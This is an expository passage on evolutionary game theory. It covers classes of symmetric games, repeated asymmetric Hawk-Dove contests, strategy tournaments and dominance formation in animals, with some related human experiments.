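Böörs and colleagues classify symmetric games by the signs of c₁ and c₂ and by the order of the three numbers by size. Each of the two signs can be positive or negative, and the three numbers can be ordered in six ways, which gives 2 × 2 × 6 = 24 classes. Some boundaries between these classes separate games that have the same payoff ordering. In Deadlock, for instance, T + S exceeds 2P when c₂ is negative, so patient players can do better by taking turns.

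Another line, c₁ = 0, divides Chicken according to whether T + S exceeds 2R. If it does, two players who take turns defecting earn more than two who always cooperate. Some researchers have argued that only games with T + S below 2R are proper Chicken games, because otherwise mutual cooperation is not the best the pair can do. Böörs and colleagues count both kinds as Chicken but separate them, citing experiments by Rapoport and his co-authors in which players learned fairly quickly to exploit a T + S above 2R.

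The drivers at the snowdrift are exactly on this line, as are animals that split a prize without loss. A small change in the story would move the drivers off it. If two people shovelling together need less total effort than one working alone, R rises and sharing the work is best. If they get in each other's way, R falls and taking turns is best. The payoff ordering can still be T > R > S > P in both cases.

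Böörs and colleagues tested their boundaries by simulating repeated games. A strategy consisted of an opening move and a response to each of the four possible results of the previous round, so there were 2⁵ = 32 strategies. In each generation, every strategy played all the others for 50 rounds, and the more successful ones left more copies, with rare mutations. The simulations ran for a million generations, and the results come from the last 2,000.

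The mix of surviving strategies changed abruptly only at the boundaries between classes. The frequency of Tit-for-Tat, for example, changed at the line T + S = 2R. At the line between PD and Deadlock, the frequency changed for a strategy that always defects, because it opens by defecting and then repeats its own last move. Seven of the eight boundaries marked such a change, all except the line c₁ = c₂.

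These results support the scheme as a guide to repeated play, at least among players who remember only one round, but they can't show that the extra lines matter in a single round. Böörs and colleagues accept that some readers might not count such simulations as empirical evidence.

The split is most useful for telling whether players conflict because their interests are opposed or because they are failing to act on a shared one. It is harder to use for unequal animals, because doubling all of A's payoffs changes the average in each cell, and therefore the split, without changing any of A's choices. The 24 classes cover only symmetric games, so they exclude PD–Snowdrift and Deadlock–Snowdrift. Böörs and colleagues leave extending them to unequal games for later work.

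## The same two animals meeting again and again

Animals that live in a group compete for food day after day with the same neighbours, who are rarely their equals in strength. Because they meet repeatedly, each animal can respond to what the other did before. Which of R and P is larger doesn't affect any best reply in a single round, but over repeated rounds it can determine whether two animals share the food or fight over it.

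### The threat to fight for ever

Suppose each animal plays Dove until the other plays Hawk, and then plays Hawk in every later round. Game theorists call this strategy Grim.

If A keeps sharing, it gets half the prize in every round:

1/2 + δ/2 + δ²/2 + … = 1/[2(1 − δ)]

If A plays Hawk, it gets the whole prize once and its expected fighting payoff in every later round:

1 + δμA + δ²μA + … = 1 + δμA/(1 − δ)

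A will share only if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − δ gives

1/2 ≥ 1 − δ + δμA

δ(1 − μA) ≥ 1/2

δ ≥ 1/[2(1 − μA)]

B's condition is the same with μB in place of μA. Since μB is smaller, B needs less patience, and it is the stronger animal that is more tempted to stop sharing. With a winner's cost of 0.1 and a loser's cost of 0.2, the thresholds are:

| A's chance of winning | μA | Discount factor A needs | Discount factor B needs |
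|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.35 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| 60% | 0.46 | 0.93 | 0.66 |
| 63.6% | 0.50 | 1 | 0.63 |

At δ = 0.9, two evenly matched animals can share indefinitely. But if animal A wins 60% of fights, it gets a total of 5.14 by playing Hawk and 5 by sharing, so it plays Hawk.

A's threshold reaches 1 exactly where its ordering changes from PD to Deadlock. There, A gets as much from a fight as from half the prize, so fighting for ever doesn't punish it. Its opponent has no harsher threat, because an animal with a positive fighting payoff can always get at least that payoff by playing Hawk.

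### When the weaker animal would rather yield

In a PD the threat is credible because mutual Hawk is an equilibrium of the stage game.

In a PD–Snowdrift game, B does better by yielding than by fighting. B could instead threaten to return to an equilibrium of the stage game, but in the only one, A plays Hawk and B plays Dove. That is A's best outcome, so carrying out the threat would reward A with the whole prize in every later round.

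A more complicated threat can still work. A player's floor is the most it can guarantee itself however the opponent plays. By the folk theorem, a family of results about repeated games, an equilibrium can give the players any feasible average payoffs above their floors if they are patient enough. In a PD–Snowdrift game, A's floor is μA and B's is 0. Equal sharing gives each animal 1/2, which is above both floors.

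Suppose the loser's cost is 0.6 and A wins 70% of fights, so that μA = 0.45 and μB = −0.15. Suppose also that one Hawk move leads to 11 rounds of fighting, after which the animals share again, and that the count restarts if either plays Dove during those rounds. At δ = 0.995, A gains 0.5 from its Hawk move and then loses slightly more than that, because each round of fighting gives it 0.05 less than sharing would. B loses about 1.6 in total from the fighting, but the sharing that follows is worth about 95, so B is willing to fight all 11 rounds. The game is classed as threat-vulnerable in Rapoport and Guyer's scheme for a similar reason. But the arrangement requires both animals to keep count, and A to believe that B will go on fighting at a loss, whereas neither has to remember anything if A always takes the prize and B always yields.

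When both animals have the Snowdrift ordering, sharing needs less patience than in a PD. They can agree that whichever breaks the arrangement must yield forever. The offender gets 1 once and 0 afterwards, so sharing is better whenever δ is at least 1/2. The threat is credible because either animal would rather yield than fight a Hawk.

If A has the Deadlock ordering, equal sharing is impossible at any discount factor, because A's floor is above 1/2. A Deadlock–PD pair can still avoid fighting by taking unequal turns, an uneven division that a single round with a fixed equal split rules out. With a loser's cost of 0.2 and A winning 70% of fights, A averages 0.57 and B 0.13 if they always fight. If A takes the prize in two rounds out of three and B in the third, they average about 0.67 and 0.33. The threat of a return to fighting keeps both to this pattern if δ is at least 0.76.

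### Sixteen strategies in a tournament

The folk theorem allows so many equilibria that it rarely predicts which one animals will reach. Hall and colleagues therefore looked for evolutionarily stable strategies by running computer tournaments that paired each strategy with itself and every other strategy. Each contest lasted 1,000 rounds with a discount factor of 0.995. The winner's cost was 0.1 and the loser's was 0.2, 0.6 or 1.2. They averaged the results of 10,000 contests for each pairing, with A's chance of winning spread evenly between 0 and 1.

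Seven of the sixteen strategies used pA, which the animals knew from the start. One, called Bully, played Hawk when the animal using it was the stronger and Dove when it was the weaker. Another, called Nash, played an equilibrium of the stage game in every round. Several of the others used Tit for Tat in only some classes of game. The nine strategies that ignored pA were Always Hawk, Always Dove, three that played Dove at a fixed rate, Tit for Tat, Grim, Pavlov and a modified Pavlov that counted winning a fight as a good result.

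Only one pure strategy was evolutionarily stable at all three costs. "PD Tit for Tat" plays Tit for Tat if its own ordering is PD and its opponent's is PD or Deadlock. Otherwise it plays an equilibrium of the stage game, and in a Snowdrift game it chooses the one in which the weaker animal yields. When two such animals meet, the result depends on the class of the stage game:

| Stage game | A (stronger) | B (weaker) | Result |
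|---|---|---|---|
| PD | Tit for Tat | Tit for Tat | They share in every round |
| Deadlock–PD | Always Hawk | Tit for Tat | They fight in every round after the first |
| Snowdrift, PD–Snowdrift or Deadlock–Snowdrift | Always Hawk | Always Dove | A takes the prize in every round |

Biologists call the last result a dominance relationship. It occurs wherever the weaker animal has the Snowdrift ordering, whatever the stronger animal's ordering is. Because pA is spread evenly, the share of pairs with each result follows from the boundaries between the games:

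| Cost of losing (cL) | Share | Keep fighting | Dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 27% | 36% | 36% |
| 0.6 | 20% | 0% | 80% |
| 1.2 | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Repetition changes the outcome only in the PD, where the animals now share instead of fighting. The boundary between PD and Deadlock–PD, which made no difference in a single round, now matters a great deal to the weaker animal. At a loser's cost of 0.2, both animals get 0.5 per round when A wins slightly less than 63.6% of fights. When A wins slightly more, they fight, and A still gets about 0.5 but B gets only about 0.2.

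### A stable mixture that ignores strength

At a loser's cost of 1.2, the tournament had a second stable outcome, a mixture of 87% Pavlov and 13% modified Pavlov. Neither strategy depends on which animal is stronger.

Two Pavlov animals usually share. Each plays the opposite of its intended move 1% of the time, and when one plays Hawk by mistake, both normally play Hawk in the next round and then return to sharing. PD Tit for Tat can't invade a population of Pavlov animals. When the invader is the stronger animal, it always plays Hawk, and the Pavlov animal alternates between yielding and fighting back, which gives the invader about 0.69 per round. When the invader is the weaker animal, it always plays Dove, but a Pavlov animal that has taken the whole prize once tends to keep taking it, so the invader gets only 0.25. The invader therefore averages 0.47 per round, while Pavlov animals average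 about 0.49 against each other.

Hall and colleagues report that each animal in the mixture averages 94.3 over a whole contest, compared with 99.3 in a population of PD Tit for Tat. Any pair that never fights averages 99.3 because the two animals share the full value of the prize, however they divide it. The average animal therefore does worse in the mixture, but once a population has reached it, a few animals that respect strength cannot spread.

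### Animals that must fight to learn who is stronger

Animals can rarely judge an opponent's strength perfectly by sight. The earlier paper *Formation of Dominance Relationships via Strategy Updating in an Asymmetric Hawk-Dove Game* (Grewal, Hall and colleagues, 2013) modelled animals that work out their relative strength from the results of past contests. Hall and colleagues based a second set of tournaments on this idea, with 16 learning strategies and the nine that ignore strength.

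Each learning strategy estimates its chance of winning from the fights so far and moves towards the behaviour of PD Tit for Tat as it becomes more certain. One simple version, which starts with no expectation either way, uses the estimate

(wins + 1)/(fights + 2)

At a loser's cost of 1.2, this animal plays Hawk as long as the estimate is at least 1/2. If it loses its first fight, the estimate falls to 1/3 and it yields. It then has no more fights, so it never finds out whether it was just unlucky. A more optimistic version starts as if it had already won four fights, and gives up only after losing its first five. A weak animal does worse with this version, but a strong one is less likely to give up by mistake.

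None of the learning strategies was clearly the best, but five could be displaced only by chance, through mutants that did equally well. All five open with Hawk, fight for a limited time and then settle into a relationship without fights, unless fighting suits both animals. They need more fights when A's chance of winning is close to a value at which their behaviour should change. The least aggressive versions did badly, and so did some of the most aggressive when losing cost 1.2.

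Grim was equally hard to invade at all three costs. A learner has to play Hawk to discover its own strength, and one Hawk move makes a Grim opponent fight in every later round. Even if the learner then knew its strength exactly and chose the better of fighting on and yielding, its payoff per round, averaged over all strengths, would be about 0.37 when the loser's cost is 0.2, 0.27 when it is 0.6 and 0.19 when it is 1.2, compared with 0.5 from sharing.

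An animal that knows its strength from the start can do better against Grim, because it can share with most opponents and fight only those it expects to beat easily. Sharing is therefore more secure when the animals don't know which of them is stronger. Hall and colleagues conclude that sharing is stable only if fights do little harm and the animals are similar in strength. This holds for PD Tit for Tat, but a population of Grim animals shares however harmful fights are and however much the animals differ in strength.

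A very weak Grim animal that carried out its threat would lose almost every fight for the rest of the contest, when it could yield instead. In a population of Grim animals, the threat is almost never carried out, so selection does little to remove or preserve it. Always Dove does just as well in that population and can spread by chance until playing Hawk becomes advantageous again.

### What the list of strategies leaves out

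A strategy can be stable in a tournament only against the strategies that take part, and Hall and colleagues acknowledge that they tested few of the possible ones. PD Tit for Tat would not have been an evolutionarily stable strategy with two missing mutants included. An animal that always played Dove in a PD, and otherwise behaved like PD Tit for Tat, would do exactly as well and could spread by chance.

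The other mutant, which opens with Hawk and then copies its opponent, would do better against Tit for Tat in a PD. It would take the whole prize in the first round, yield in the second, and keep alternating. In an endless contest with δ = 0.995, its total would be 100.25, compared with 100 for sharing, because it takes the first prize. Two of these mutants would fight in every round, so the mutant would stay rare and most PD pairs would still share.

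The continual fighting in Deadlock–PD games depends more heavily on which strategies took part. All seven strategies that knew pA played Hawk in every round when they had the Deadlock ordering. Hall and colleagues justify this by saying that Hawk is then the best strategy whatever the opponent does. That is true of a single round, but both animals would do better by taking unequal turns, which no strategy in the tournament could try. *Expectation-enforcing strategies for repeated games* (2025) draws a related distinction between equality and fairness. When two players have different costs and benefits, a strategy that gives them equal payoffs no longer shares the gains from cooperation in proportion.

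All the strategies with known strength depend only on the previous round and what the animal knows about pA. An animal that remembers only one round cannot reliably make an offender yield for ever in a Snowdrift game, because after playing Dove against a Hawk, it can't tell whether it is the victim and should now play Hawk, or the offender and should keep yielding.

*Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) compares strategies that remember one round with strategies that remember two. With a population of 1,000 and a mutation rate of 1 in 100, players who remembered two rounds reached the highest possible average payoff in all 289 symmetric games tested, which included PD and Snowdrift games. Players who remembered one round often fell short in games that Nowak counts as Snowdrift, but these failures occurred where S > R, which is outside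 the ordering T > R > S > P. For two equal animals competing over a prize, the highest average payoff means only that they never fight. They may share, take turns, or one may always yield.

### Why a mixed strategy does not beat the convention

One of the seven informed strategies, "Mixed Nash", used the formula for the mixed equilibrium with the two losses swapped. Correcting the error would not have changed the result at a loser's cost of 1.2. At that cost, PD Tit for Tat behaves exactly like Bully and Nash, with the stronger animal always playing Hawk and the weaker always playing Dove.

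Any mixed strategy loses against this convention in both roles. When the mixing animal is stronger, its opponent yields, so whenever it plays Dove it gets half the prize instead of all of it. When it is weaker, it loses |μB| on average whenever it plays Hawk. Changing the probabilities changes the size of these losses, but the animal avoids them entirely only if it never plays Dove when stronger and never plays Hawk when weaker.

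Mixed Nash averaged 96.4 against PD Tit for Tat, while PD Tit for Tat averaged 99.3 against itself. The correct mix would average only about 94, because it plays Dove more often when it is the stronger animal and Hawk more often when it is the weaker. The convention could also invade a population that played the correct mix, just as Bourgeois can.

### Strengths that change and costs of looking

Hall and colleagues keep each animal's strength fixed throughout a contest. But in many species, winning a fight makes an animal more likely to win the next one, even against a stranger, and losing makes it more likely to lose. The review *Game theory in biology* describes these winner and loser effects as common but not universal. *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* simulates them by having each result change the fighting power of both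 animals. If real animals work this way, early fights could create a difference in strength that seems to have existed all along, and two equally strong animals that began by testing each other could end up in a Deadlock–Snowdrift game.

Fights can also cause lasting damage. In *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution*, injuries reduce an animal's fighting ability, and animals learn something about their relative strength by observing each other. Dominance hierarchies formed in all 12 simulated cases, which supports Hall and colleagues' finding that dominance arises under a wide range of conditions. In *Game theory elucidates how competitive dynamics mediate animal social networks*, animals risk losing food by assessing an opponent, rather than being harmed by learning through fights. While one animal assesses its opponent, the opponent can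 start eating. Weaker animals might accept that risk to avoid an injury, but doing so would make less sense when fights do little harm.

Hall and colleagues cite earlier observations of real animals, in which a short period of assessment was followed by a long period with few fights. These observations fit the learning strategies, but also models with winner and loser effects. A sharper test would measure how much losing harms an animal and each animal's chance of winning, then check whether pairs change from sharing to fighting or dominance at the predicted boundaries.

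Dominance can also develop without any difference in strength. In *Evolutionary instability of selfish learning in repeated games*, McAvoy, Kates-Harbeck and colleagues (2022) simulated pairs of equal players who repeatedly made small changes to their strategies. A selfish learner kept a change only if it raised its own payoff. In repeated Snowdrift games, two selfish learners often ended with one always cooperating and the other always defecting, and their starting strategies and chance determined which player took which role. If one of them instead tried to raise the pair's total payoff and keep the two payoffs close, the players usually both cooperated or took turns.

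Selfish learners also had trouble reaching the sharing that PD Tit for Tat maintains. In a repeated PD in which cooperating lowered a player's own payoff by 1 and raised the other player's by 2, only about 6% of selfish pairs ended in mutual cooperation, and most ended in mutual defection. Two animals that start from other strategies may therefore not reach sharing, even though it is stable once established.

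People may resist an unequal relationship even when accepting it would raise their own payoff. McAvoy and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people unknowingly played a repeated PD against a computer program. Some faced a generous program and others an extortionate one, which took the larger share of the gains. Against either program, people got the highest payoff by cooperating in every round. They cooperated 31.3% of the time in the first three rounds. By the last three, the rate had risen to 85.4% against the generous program but only to 33.3% against the extortionate one. The difference disappeared when people knew they were playing a computer, so they were probably reacting to unfair treatment and not just failing to learn which choice gave the highest payoff. A person in the weaker animal's position might therefore keep fighting where the payoff ordering predicts that they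 would yield.
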